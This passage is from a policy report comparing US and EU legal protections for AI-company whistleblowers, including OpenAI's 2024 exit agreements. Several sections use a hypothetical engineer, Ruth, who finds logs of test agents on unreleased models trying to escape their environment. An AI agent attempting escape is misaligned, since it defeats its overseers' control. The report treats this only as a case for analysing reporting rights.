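Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, so he can't advance it himself. That committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, received the groups' letter. LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *S. 1792*, lists the referral as the only action and records no floor debate.

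On 24 June 2026, Grassley and Coons filed amendment 6115 to the annual defence authorization bill, which Congress treats as legislation it has to pass. Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment's protections as nearly identical to those in S.1792 and call it the proposal's best chance of a vote. They also say it extends protection to contractors, but S.1792 already covers them, so the main change is that the protections would be part of the defence bill.

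The Congressional Record (2026) lists 541 amendments that senators submitted that day, including this one. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which means it was neither adopted nor rejected and could still be voted on later. As of early December, the amendment was not confirmed to be in the final defence bill.

### A narrower draft from the House

Obernolte also has a much larger bill, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft that his office dated 2 June. It would impose federal safety duties on frontier developers and require the largest to hire licensed outside auditors to check, among other things, whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The draft's whistleblower section copies the procedure, remedies and ban on waivers from S.1792 almost word for word.

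The draft differs in what people can report. It leaves out security vulnerabilities as a separate category and defines an AI violation as a breach of federal law. It protects warnings about dangers that break no law only through a cross-reference, which covers "any other lawful disclosure" under the whistleblower rules for federal employees. Those rules protect reports of gross mismanagement, abuse of authority, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

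If a court read the cross-reference broadly, the draft would protect more disclosures than S.1792 does, because the rules for federal employees don't require that anyone failed to respond to the danger. But those rules concern disclosures by government employees and applicants for government jobs, so a company could argue that they don't cover disclosures by its engineers. If a court agreed, the draft would protect only reports of lawbreaking. Congress could remove the doubt by writing the danger test into the section.

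| Question | S.1792 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Can staff report a breach of federal AI law? | Yes | Yes |
| Can they report weak security around an advanced model? | Yes | Only if it breaks federal law or a court accepts the cross-reference |
| Can they report a grave danger that breaks no law? | Yes, if the company hasn't responded appropriately | Only if a court accepts the cross-reference |
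| Does it protect contractors and former staff? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it protect an outside testing firm's staff? | Only against their own firm | Only against their own firm |
| Does it override state AI laws? | No | Yes, those on model development, for three years |

On 19 November 2026, three House members released an outline of a newer proposal, the SAFE AI Act, and they are still seeking comments on the text. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, describes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but it doesn't mention whistleblowers. The act's new duties would still help whistleblowers if Congress also passed S.1792, because breaking them would be a reportable violation.

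### The argument over the danger test

The case for protecting warnings of lawful danger has five premises:

1. Staff often see dangers before regulators do.
2. Some of the gravest dangers don't break any law.
3. Some staff will keep quiet if a warning could cost them their jobs.
4. The government can do something useful with a warning even when nobody has broken a law.
5. Courts can distinguish a warning of serious danger from an ordinary disagreement at work.

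The groups' letter to Cassidy relies mainly on the first three. It cites engineers who exposed AI models released without proper safeguards, and former staff who disclosed data on harm to young people online. According to the letter, many of these disclosures concerned conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal.

The second premise is true now, but new laws could weaken it. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes talks among Klobuchar and the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz about a legal duty to design advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. If Congress created that duty, many warnings of catastrophe would become reports of lawbreaking. Warnings about smaller dangers, such as a model that might kill five people, would probably still need a danger test. The negotiators had not published any text by mid-September.

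Supporters say less about the fourth premise. A member of Congress can question a company or hold a hearing, but neither step stops an imminent release. The Senate talks also cover a power to block unsafe models, which would make an early warning more useful. Without that power, the danger test would protect employees who report a danger but may do little to reduce it.

In California, business groups attacked the fifth premise as vague and wanted protection to stay tied to illegal acts. Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal whistleblower law has used the words "substantial and specific" for decades, and that courts haven't made employees wait for a catastrophe. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court asked how likely the harm was, how soon it might come and how serious it would be.

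Ruth could answer two of these questions fairly well, because agents looked for a way out in several runs and the larger test is next month. She would have more trouble showing how serious the harm would be, since an escaped agent might only waste computing time. The precedents give a court the questions to ask, but not the accident statistics that make them easier to answer in transport or medicine. They also offer little guidance on dangers to national security, which S.1792 adds to the older test.

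The bill's test is also vaguer than it needs to be. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026), Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but want to delete the words about a failure to "appropriately respond". They point out that no other federal whistleblower law has such a condition and that the bill doesn't define it. A company could cite any response, even a cosmetic one, and argue that the warning was never protected.

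The bill asks only for a reasonable belief, so they overstate the burden when they write that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the inadequate response. But the wording creates another problem for the first person to notice a danger, who may report it before the company has had any chance to respond. If Ruth told her manager on the day she found the escape attempts, the company would not yet have failed to respond adequately. She would be safer if she waited until the company had ignored someone else, but the law should encourage her to report the danger right away.

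Deleting the condition would burden a careful company very little, because protecting a report only stops the company from punishing the person who made it. Legislators may have included the condition to avoid treating the existence of a danger as misconduct, since work on advanced AI can be dangerous even when a company handles it well. But a report can be protected without a finding that the company did anything wrong.

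The second objection is that protecting more warnings would leak more trade secrets and security details. S.1792 limits this risk by protecting only lawful acts and by not covering disclosures to the press or the public. These limits help less with reports of security vulnerabilities, since a good report explains how a thief could get in. An employee could send one to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, and the bill has no rules on how their offices must store it. A secure federal channel, with staff who can read technical reports, would address much of this objection without narrowing who may speak.

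A federal danger test would overlap with those in New York and California, and an employer might have to answer the same complaint under two laws. But most states protect only reports of lawbreaking, so an engineer in one of those states may have no protection for a warning that a model could help someone start an epidemic. S.1792 has no clause that displaces state law, so staff in New York would keep their state protections.

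### What critics say is missing

Gitau and colleagues also list people and losses that the bill doesn't reach.

**Equity.** The bill doubles back pay but doesn't specify whether back pay includes shares. Gitau and colleagues think the present wording probably lets a whistleblower recover lost equity, but they call the case law thin and contested. They cite *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a court held that stock options aren't wages.

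An engineer on Anthropic's median pay of about $557,000, half of which we assume is equity, would lose about $1.1 million in two years without work. If a court counted only her salary, double back pay would also come to about $1.1 million, so the doubling would only make up for the lost equity. If it counted the equity too, she would get about $2.2 million. Gitau and colleagues describe a remedy that covers only 20–30% of the harm. That figure is too low for this engineer, but it could be right for an early employee whose unvested shares have risen several times in value. Their amendment would explicitly include equity in the definition of back pay, so a lawyer could at least tell an employee beforehand how much she could recover.

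They also want fines, because even a large award may not deter a rich company. They point out that a $600,000 payout is less than an hour's worth of the $6 billion a year that one company might spend on stock pay. Their proposed maximum fine is 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation, which would be $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. Under their proposal, managers who deliberately retaliate could also go to prison. Individual liability might make managers more careful, but it could also make them afraid to dismiss anyone who has ever filed a report.

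The bill bans dismissal and harassment but doesn't mention immigration status. A worker on an H-1B visa, the most common type for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country. But she would have to wait 180 days before taking her case to court.

The aviation rules allow the Department of Labor to order preliminary reinstatement if it finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated. That could help only if the department acts before the worker's visa runs out. Gitau and colleagues propose permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending. The worker would need documents showing that she made a disclosure and what her employer did next. This requirement matters because a right to stay gives people a reason to file weak complaints.

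Independent organisations test models before release, often under unpaid partnerships with the developer. Their researchers may see that a developer reported only the flattering results. S.1792 ties protection to whoever pays the worker, so it has the same gap as California law and wouldn't stop the developer from shutting out a researcher who disclosed this.

Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone whom a developer gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement. Their worry about narrow definitions has a good precedent in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Grassley and another senator complained that the Department of Labor had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that act, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress later amended the law to cover subsidiaries.

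The Great American AI Act would expand this group by giving licensed auditors access to developers' unredacted records. An auditing firm would have to alert the US attorney general within seven days if it found that a developer's failure to follow the audit rules posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An auditor who thought her own firm was too lenient could report the matter herself, but the draft wouldn't protect her against the developer.

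The only legal violations S.1792 covers are violations of federal law, so it wouldn't protect a report that a company had broken its safety framework under SB 53, unless the company had also failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws too. Employees in California would gain little because section 1102.5 already protects them, but the change would help contractors and employees of Californian companies who work in states with weaker laws.

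The ban on waivers helps an employee who reports despite her confidentiality agreement, but it doesn't stop a company from asking her to sign one that scares her out of reporting. Gitau and colleagues propose making it illegal to impede a report, as a securities rule already does for tips to the SEC.

They would also protect public disclosure if official channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. Ganz and Koch, two of the four authors, have elsewhere stopped short of asking American legislators for this. Such a rule would make the objection about leaks much stronger, because nobody can make a security flaw secret again after a newspaper has printed it.

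### What a federal override would do

The Great American AI Act would stop states from making or enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) interprets this as covering the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft exempts laws that apply to everyone and rules about models already in use.

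Section 1102.5 in California and section 740 in New York would survive because they apply to every industry. Section 740's danger test would still apply to New York employees. SB 53's whistleblower chapter is less certain to survive. California could argue that a ban on retaliation regulates employment, not model development. A company could answer that the chapter isn't a general law because it applies only to frontier developers.

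Even the general laws would become less useful. Section 1102.5 protects Ruth if she reports that her company broke its framework, because SB 53 makes that illegal. If California couldn't enforce the duty to follow the framework, she would need a federal duty to replace it. The Great American AI Act would create one for large developers, and section 1102.5 also protects reports of federal violations. She would be worse off under an override without matching federal duties, because breaking the framework might no longer be illegal.

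California's covered employees could lose the protection they gained in January 2026 for reporting dangers that break no law, and get only the uncertain cross-reference in its place. S.1792 would fill that gap if Congress passed it alongside the override. The Senate negotiators are also considering an override, whereas the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act say their proposal would set a minimum that states could exceed.

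The Great American AI Act's override and its duties on safety frameworks and audits would end after three years unless Congress renewed them. The act's whistleblower section has no end date. In the fourth year, without renewal, Ruth would still have a federal right to report violations, but the federal rules her company was most likely to break would be gone. She would again depend on whatever safety laws California still had.

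## Protection and reporting in the European Union

EU law already protects many AI workers who report breaches, whereas S.1792 is still a bill. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, provides this protection in one sentence. Under that provision, as reproduced in *Article 87* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, an older law "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of people who report them.

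The older law is *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive. It protects people who report breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety, privacy and public health. A directive requires member states to pass their own laws, so a worker in Dublin who loses her job would sue under Irish law.

### Before and after August 2026

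Companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, but Article 87, which covers whistleblower protection, has applied only since 2 August 2026. During the year in between, staff who reported a breach of those duties had no clear protection.

The gap mattered more from November 2025, when the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on these models, opened a reporting tool for insiders. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, explains that confidentiality was the main safeguard until August 2026. A cautious employee therefore had good reason to wait eight months before using the tool.

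Koch's AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) disagreed about how wide the gap was. Its *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argues that the AI Act is a product safety law and that the Directive already covered product safety. This is plausible, but the Directive covers product safety through a list of named laws, and the AI Act is newer than the original list. A worker whose employer punished her for a report in spring 2026 might have to persuade a court of AIWI's argument. Her case would be stronger if the conduct she reported also broke a law on the list, such as the EU's data protection regulation.

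In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The regulation makes 43 numbered changes to the Act but does not change Article 87, the Directive or the starting date of 2 August 2026.

The Omnibus changed what workers can report. It postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Until then, an engineer who finds that a system lacks the risk controls those duties require will usually have no breach to report. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026, so staff can report a company that sells one from that date.

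### Who may report, and what

The Directive covers far more people than SB 53 does. It protects employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and anyone who works under the supervision of a contractor or supplier. Former workers and job applicants qualify too. Protection doesn't depend on job title, so an engineer who builds the billing system is covered in the same way as a safety tester.

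The Directive also protects organisations that a whistleblower works for, and its list of forbidden retaliation includes cancelling a contract for goods or services. If a tester at an outside firm reports that a developer hid bad results, and the developer cancels the firm's contract, the firm should therefore have a claim against the developer. In the United States, California law and S.1792 would protect the tester only against her own employer.

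The Directive restricts the subject of a report more than New York law does, because it has no general danger test. A report must concern a breach of EU law, which the Directive defines as an act or omission that is unlawful or that defeats the purpose of the rules. The second part of this definition could help an employee whose company runs a required safety test on a deliberately weakened version of a model. She may also report a breach that is "very likely to occur", or an attempt to conceal a breach. She is protected even if her information turns out to be wrong, as long as she had reasonable grounds to believe it was true.

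The AI Act makes up for much of the missing danger test. Companies that provide the most advanced models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate "systemic risks", report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. Systemic risks are, roughly, large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. An employee who believes that a released model could help someone start an epidemic can report that her company has failed to mitigate a systemic risk. In California she might instead have to find a specific promise in a framework that the company wrote for itself.

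The guide to the AI Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu also lists weak security around one of these models as an example of a reportable breach. Weak security is easier to show than a failure to mitigate a risk, because a company can always argue that it has done enough to mitigate the risk.

The Directive doesn't override national rules on classified information or lawyers' duty of confidentiality. An engineer who works on a secret military contract would need separate advice.

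### Choosing a channel

Companies with 50 or more workers must have a confidential internal reporting channel and appoint an impartial person or department to follow up on reports. Member states must encourage workers to use this channel first when the company can deal with the problem and the worker sees no risk of retaliation. Workers can still go straight to a public authority without losing protection, whereas in New York they are normally expected to tell their employer first. Workers who report to an EU body, such as the AI Office, get the same protection as those who report to a national authority.

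The recipients have similar deadlines. The Directive sets them for companies and national authorities, and the AI Office has set its own, according to Pingen.

| Step | Company | National authority | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm receipt | 7 days | 7 days, unless this could expose the whistleblower or she asks it not to | 7 working days |
| Decide whether it is the right recipient | No separate deadline | Must pass a misdirected report on within a "reasonable" time | 14 working days |
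| Explain what it has done or plans to do | 3 months after confirming receipt | 3 months, or 6 in justified cases | 3 months, or 6 in exceptional cases |

Ganz and Koch recommend similar deadlines for American agencies. These deadlines guarantee an answer but don't require quick action. If Ruth reported the escape attempts today, the recipient could comply with the Directive by answering her in three months, after next month's larger test.

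The Directive protects her if she goes public after reporting to an authority and nobody has taken appropriate action by the deadline. She can go public without reporting to an authority first if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for example because it could do irreversible damage. She can also do so if reporting to an authority would put her at risk of retaliation or has little chance of success, perhaps because the company would destroy the evidence.

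No American law or bill discussed so far offers AI staff a comparable option. Using the European option is still risky, because a court will judge afterwards whether the danger looked imminent. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, member states have also written it into national law in different ways, often with restrictions that make it a last resort.

Privately sending a memo to an outside safety organisation is neither a public disclosure, which puts information in the public domain, nor a report to an authority. The Directive therefore might not have protected the three researchers whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026, even if they had worked in Paris.

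### If the employer retaliates

A worker who sues has to show that she made a report and then suffered harm. The court must presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it had "duly justified grounds". Under S.1792, she would also have to show that her report contributed to the harm.

Suppose Ruth reports a breach in March and loses her job in a reorganisation in May. In the EU, she could begin a retaliation claim with a copy of her report and her dismissal letter. The company would then have to explain why the reorganisation eliminated her job. It can do this if the reason is genuine and it has kept good records. The rule helps most when all the evidence about a manager's motives is in the company's files.

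The Directive lists 15 kinds of retaliation, including bad references, damage to someone's reputation on social media, and industry blacklists. Blacklisting is a serious threat in AI because only a few companies train the most advanced models. An engineer who wins back pay from one of them may still struggle to find similar work if the others won't hire her.

No contract can waive these rights, not even an agreement to take future disputes to private arbitration. A confidentiality agreement doesn't make a worker liable for a report if she had reasonable grounds to believe that disclosing the information was necessary to reveal the breach. Ruth could attach the logs that show the escape attempts, but she would struggle to justify attaching the model's weights. Member states must also penalise companies that hinder reporting. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add a prohibition on hindering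 reporting to S.1792.

A whistleblower is entitled to "full compensation" and to temporary court orders while her case is pending, but national law determines the details. The Directive doesn't mention shares, but it lists financial loss as a form of retaliation, so an engineer would have a good argument for recovering her lost equity. The Directive has no rule on residence permits, so a foreign worker might have to leave the country before her case ends.

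### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is open to people with a professional connection to a company that provides either general-purpose models or AI systems that the AI Office supervises. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. AIWI calls the tool the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI.

Whistleblowers can use the tool without giving their names. AI Office staff can post questions in a secure inbox, where whistleblowers can answer them and check the status of their reports. This is especially useful for technical reports, because an official who can't interpret a test log can ask the person who sent it, which would be impossible with an unsigned letter.

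Once an inspector asked about runs that so few people saw, Ruth's managers might still guess that she was the source. She would keep her protection, because the Directive covers anonymous whistleblowers who are later identified.

According to AIWI, three dedicated staff members receive all reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent to share information that could identify her. AIWI also says the office adopted the Directive's confidentiality standards voluntarily, since those standards bind national authorities but not EU bodies. AIWI advised the office on its policies, so it isn't an independent judge of the tool, and it acknowledges that it can't verify the safeguards in practice.

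A whistleblower has to choose the right form, because the AI Office also takes complaints from the public and from businesses that build products on another company's model. The form for the public, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, and the form for businesses both require a name and contact details.

The office accepts some reports that the law doesn't protect. According to AIWI, the office invites reports of activities that "could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", as well as possible violations of the AI Act. An employee could therefore warn the office about a danger that breaks no rule. If her employer found out and fired her, the Directive might not help, because she hadn't reported a breach of EU law. She would be wise to name the article that she thinks her company has broken.

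The office has much more power to act on a report than California's attorney general has to act on a warning about a danger that breaks no law. The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents about a model, evaluate it, and require the company to restrict or withdraw it. The Digital Omnibus gives the office further powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Its inspectors can enter business premises in the EU, copy data, question staff and order the company to give them access to a system. They can open an inquiry on their own initiative, so an anonymous tip can be enough to start one.

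Fines for most infringements involving these systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to PPC Land. For a company with €5 billion in revenue, 3% is €150 million, while the maximum penalty for breaking SB 53's transparency rules is $1 million. The office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate.

The Commission's page for the tool gives no figures on how many reports the office has received, how many it investigated or what it found. The Directive doesn't require the office to publish any. Member states must send the Commission yearly statistics, if they are available centrally, on reports to their national authorities, the investigations that followed and their outcomes, and any estimated financial damage and money recovered.

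These statistics leave out reports to the AI Office and reports that stay inside companies. The Directive doesn't require a separate count of AI cases, so a warning about a dangerous model could be included in the same total as a tip about mislabelled food. It also doesn't require a count of whistleblowers who suffered retaliation.

### Differences between member states

The European Union gave member states until 17 December 2021 to bring their laws into line with the Directive, and many missed the deadline. In April 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €7 million, plus €40,000 for each further day of delay. In March 2025 it ordered Germany to pay €34 million, and Czechia, Hungary, Estonia and Luxembourg to pay about €5 million between them.

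In a July 2024 report, the Commission found shortcomings in how member states had implemented central parts of the Directive, including which breaches their laws cover, the conditions for protection and the safeguards against retaliation. An employee could therefore meet every condition in the Directive but fail to meet stricter ones in her national law. She could ask the court to interpret that law in line with the Directive, but when deciding whether to report, she can't count on the court agreeing.

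National laws may also be more generous, since the Directive only sets a minimum. Each country decides, for example, whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. Protection under Article 87 may vary by country because some national laws cover breaches of any law, while others list the EU laws they cover. If a country hasn't added the AI Act to its list, an employer could argue that the protection doesn't apply.

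Enforcement is also uneven. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU, but national authorities supervise most other AI systems. The Digital Omnibus cites delays in setting up these authorities as one reason for postponing the duties on high-risk systems. Workers can report a general-purpose model to an established office with specialist staff, but a worker reporting a hospital's diagnostic software may have to deal with an authority that is still hiring.

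### A Dublin office, a San Francisco office and an unreleased model

Suppose an engineer in Dublin works for the Irish subsidiary of a California AI company and learns that headquarters skipped a required evaluation of a model it sells in Europe. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act, shows that the Act applies to companies that place models on the EU market, wherever those companies are based. The Directive covers breaches at other organisations that a worker deals with through her job, so it covers this breach even though headquarters made the decision in California.

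She can report to the company, an Irish authority or the AI Office. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act also protects reports that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if nobody has broken a law. Her shares are less protected, because American companies often grant shares through the parent company under American law. She might win her case in Ireland and still have to pursue the parent in the United States for the shares.

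Employees in San Francisco can also report to the AI Office, but AIWI says that the EU's protection against retaliation won't cover them unless EU law governs their contracts. California's general whistleblower law won't protect them either, because it only covers reports about breaches of federal, state and local rules. Federal law gives immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to American officials, but not to European ones. Securities law might protect employees if the company also misled its investors, but they would have to report separately to the SEC.

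His best option is probably to look for a violation of American law in the same facts, such as the company breaking a promise in its SB 53 framework, and report it to California's attorney general. That report would be protected. If he also wrote to the AI Office, he would be relying on the office to keep his report confidential, and the company could try to justify firing him by citing that message.

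Unreleased models are the hardest case, even for staff in Europe. If the Dublin engineer learns that the company will release a model in the EU next week without an evaluation that the AI Act requires, she can report it before the release because the breach is very likely to occur. But if the company plans to use the model only inside its own offices, or to sell it only in the United States, she may have no breach of the Act to report, even if the model is dangerous.

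Ruth would have this problem if she worked in Dublin. The agents that looked for a way to escape were running on unreleased models, and the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. She could check whether a model the company already sells in the EU has the same flaw, or whether the agents had obtained personal data, which could breach data protection law. She could also rely on the Irish rule about danger to health or safety if she reasonably believed an escape was likely to endanger someone. In a country without such a rule, she might have less protection than in San Francisco, where SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover the risks of using models inside the company.

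## OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements and contracts that silence staff

Contracts can still deter staff whom these laws protect. The best-documented examples in the AI industry are the exit papers that OpenAI used until May 2024. Departing staff had to choose between keeping shares they had already earned and being free to criticize the company, and those who signed could not warn colleagues who left later.

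### The exit papers

An employee who resigned in early 2024 received a letter and a contract called a general release. In the letter, OpenAI (2024) told her that she had to sign a release within 60 days to keep her vested equity, which took the form of units in a holding company. But the release lapsed unless she signed it within seven days. All she got for signing was permission to keep units that were already hers. In return:

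- she could never make disparaging statements about OpenAI, its staff or its investors "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation";
- she could disclose the release's terms only to her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, and she was liable if any of them told someone else;
- she could not disclose company information, including policies, practices and staffing, without written consent from the chief operating officer;
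- she gave up any legal claims she already had, including claims over whistleblowing, as far as the law allowed;
- she had to take disputes to private arbitration.

If OpenAI proved that she had broken the terms on secrecy or criticism, it could take the units back and make her pay damages and its legal costs.

The news site Vox obtained hundreds of pages of these documents, along with emails that show how the company applied them. When one departing employee asked for an extra week to review the release, a company representative refused. The company warned another, who had asked for two weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity".

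A third departing employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new papers that instead threatened to exclude him from future tender offers if he didn't sign. Tender offers are occasional sales that a private company organises so that staff can turn shares into cash. He would keep his units but might wait years for another chance to sell them. This threat was harder to challenge because OpenAI could carry it out without taking away anything he owned.

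*OpenAI Fallout* (Mowshowitz, 2024) describes a conversation with someone who drafts employment agreements for a living. This person set out to defend OpenAI's practices as mostly standard, but still thought a seven-day deadline was highly unusual and left too little time to see a lawyer.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecast AI progress. According to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, he urged chief executive Sam Altman to "pivot to safety" in 2023 and felt that little changed afterwards. He quit in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit papers, which put his vested equity at risk. He valued that equity at about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. AIWI puts it at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. Both figures are estimates because unlisted shares have no market price.

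He was free to describe the terms because he hadn't signed. Mowshowitz's claim that everyone before him had signed may be too strong, because *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, names three other former employees who either didn't sign the agreement or never received it.

Vox broke the story on 17 May 2024, reporting that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it (quoted in Willison, 2024). The contract requires confidentiality only about its terms and any payment, but few people with millions at stake would have risked acknowledging that the agreement existed.

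Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he hadn't known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

On 22 May Vox published documents that made this account harder to believe. In April 2023 Altman had signed holding-company documents that let OpenAI cancel the vested equity of anyone it dismissed and decide who could join a tender offer. Kwon had signed the letter that threatened departing employees with the loss of their units. The two may not have read every page they signed, but Mowshowitz points to exit papers from as late as 29 April 2024, so the company was apparently still using the terms after Kwon's team had noticed them.

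On 23 May, OpenAI promised former employees in a memo that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed its exit papers, and would not enforce their non-disparagement terms (NBC Los Angeles, 2024). It also removed those terms from the standard papers and said it was "incredibly sorry" for not changing them sooner. The promise not to enforce the terms excluded people whose terms were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticize them.

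### Who was released

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people the company released from non-disparagement clauses. It confirmed only that it was releasing a majority of past employees, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people may have signed, and found only five who had publicly reported being released. AIWI later cited this post as evidence that the agreements had bound over 500 people, omitting the word "may".

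The figure of five counts public statements, and people had reasons not to make one. A former employee who worked at OpenAI in 2017 explained in a comment that the company's email lifted the ban on criticism but not the secrecy clause. Announcing the release would have meant admitting that there had been an agreement. This person asked for and got HR's permission to mention it, but others may have kept quiet.

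Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter, commented on the same post that she was confident the release was broad. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to beforehand told her OpenAI had released them. Many others confirmed it later, and nobody told her the opposite. People who had signed before 2019 didn't reliably get the email but could get a release by asking. OpenAI probably released most signers, since Piper's contacts, though not a random sample, are better evidence than five public statements. Piper said that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had a mutual agreement and so wasn't released. She thought the same was likely true of Anthropic's leaders, several of whom came from OpenAI.

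The legal force of the releases is less clear. Some emails released people outright, while others said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. The agreement required any change to be in a document signed by both sides. OpenAI would still struggle to win a case against someone who had relied on its written promise when speaking out.

The memo also left OpenAI in control of tender offers. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change. Mowshowitz points out that this is not a promise to treat them equally regardless of what they have signed or said.

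### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 12 days after the memo, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. They would not use contracts to forbid criticism about risks, or interfere with vested equity in response to it.
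2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They would let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

Eleven of the 13 signers came from OpenAI. All four who still worked there signed anonymously because, according to Kokotajlo, they feared retaliation. The only current employee to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

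OpenAI had already conceded much of the first demand. A spokesperson said in response to the letter that the company agreed rigorous debate was needed and that it had an anonymous integrity hotline. A company hotline doesn't meet the second demand, which also requires a route to regulators and outside experts. The third demand would have covered the kind of disclosure for which OpenAI fired three researchers in autumn 2026, as long as they revealed no trade secrets.

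The fourth demand is the most contentious, because an employee would have to judge for herself whether the other routes had failed. The signers tried to limit this risk by accepting that staff should use a company's anonymous process first, once an adequate one exists.

### The complaint to the SEC

One or more anonymous whistleblowers also filed a complaint about OpenAI's contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission, then sent a seven-page letter asking for an investigation, The Washington Post reported in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024). They alleged that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. They also alleged that staff had to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, keep the agreements themselves secret, and give up the rewards that Congress created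 for whistleblowers.

The complaint relied mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17. Under the rule, as published in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, nobody may "take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts as impeding, and the SEC also penalises companies for contract wording they have never enforced. The rule applies to any "person", so it covers private companies such as OpenAI. National Law Review's *Still more whether SEC exceeded its authority adopting Rule 21F-17* cites a New York federal court that rejected a challenge to this breadth.

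KBR, an engineering contractor, became the first company to pay a penalty under the rule in 2015. It had told witnesses in internal investigations that they could be disciplined for discussing the matter without the legal department's permission. KBR paid $130,000, according to *Rule 21F-17 Violations*, a guide by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that represented the OpenAI whistleblowers. KBR also agreed to tell employees who had signed the old wording that they didn't need permission to talk to the government. That notice may have mattered more than the fine, because it reached the people the old wording could have deterred.

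Regulatory and Compliance's *Words Matter* (2023) counts nearly two dozen actions under the rule from 2015 to October 2023, most of them over contract wording. In May 2026 the SEC fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker $148,000 because its exit agreements made staff waive SEC whistleblower awards (Richman, *Foot Locker Fine Illustrates SEC's Whistleblower Priorities*, 2026).

The strongest part of the complaint against OpenAI, that employees had to waive whistleblower awards, resembles the Foot Locker case. The published 2024 release made employees waive any "monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursued a claim on their behalf. OpenAI could argue that this means money from OpenAI, since the SEC pays its awards from a public fund, but an employee reading the release would probably conclude that she couldn't collect an award. The allegations about missing exceptions and prior consent look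 weak against this release, because it expressly let employees give information to any state or federal agency. However, the whistleblowers also complained about other agreements, which may have had different wording.

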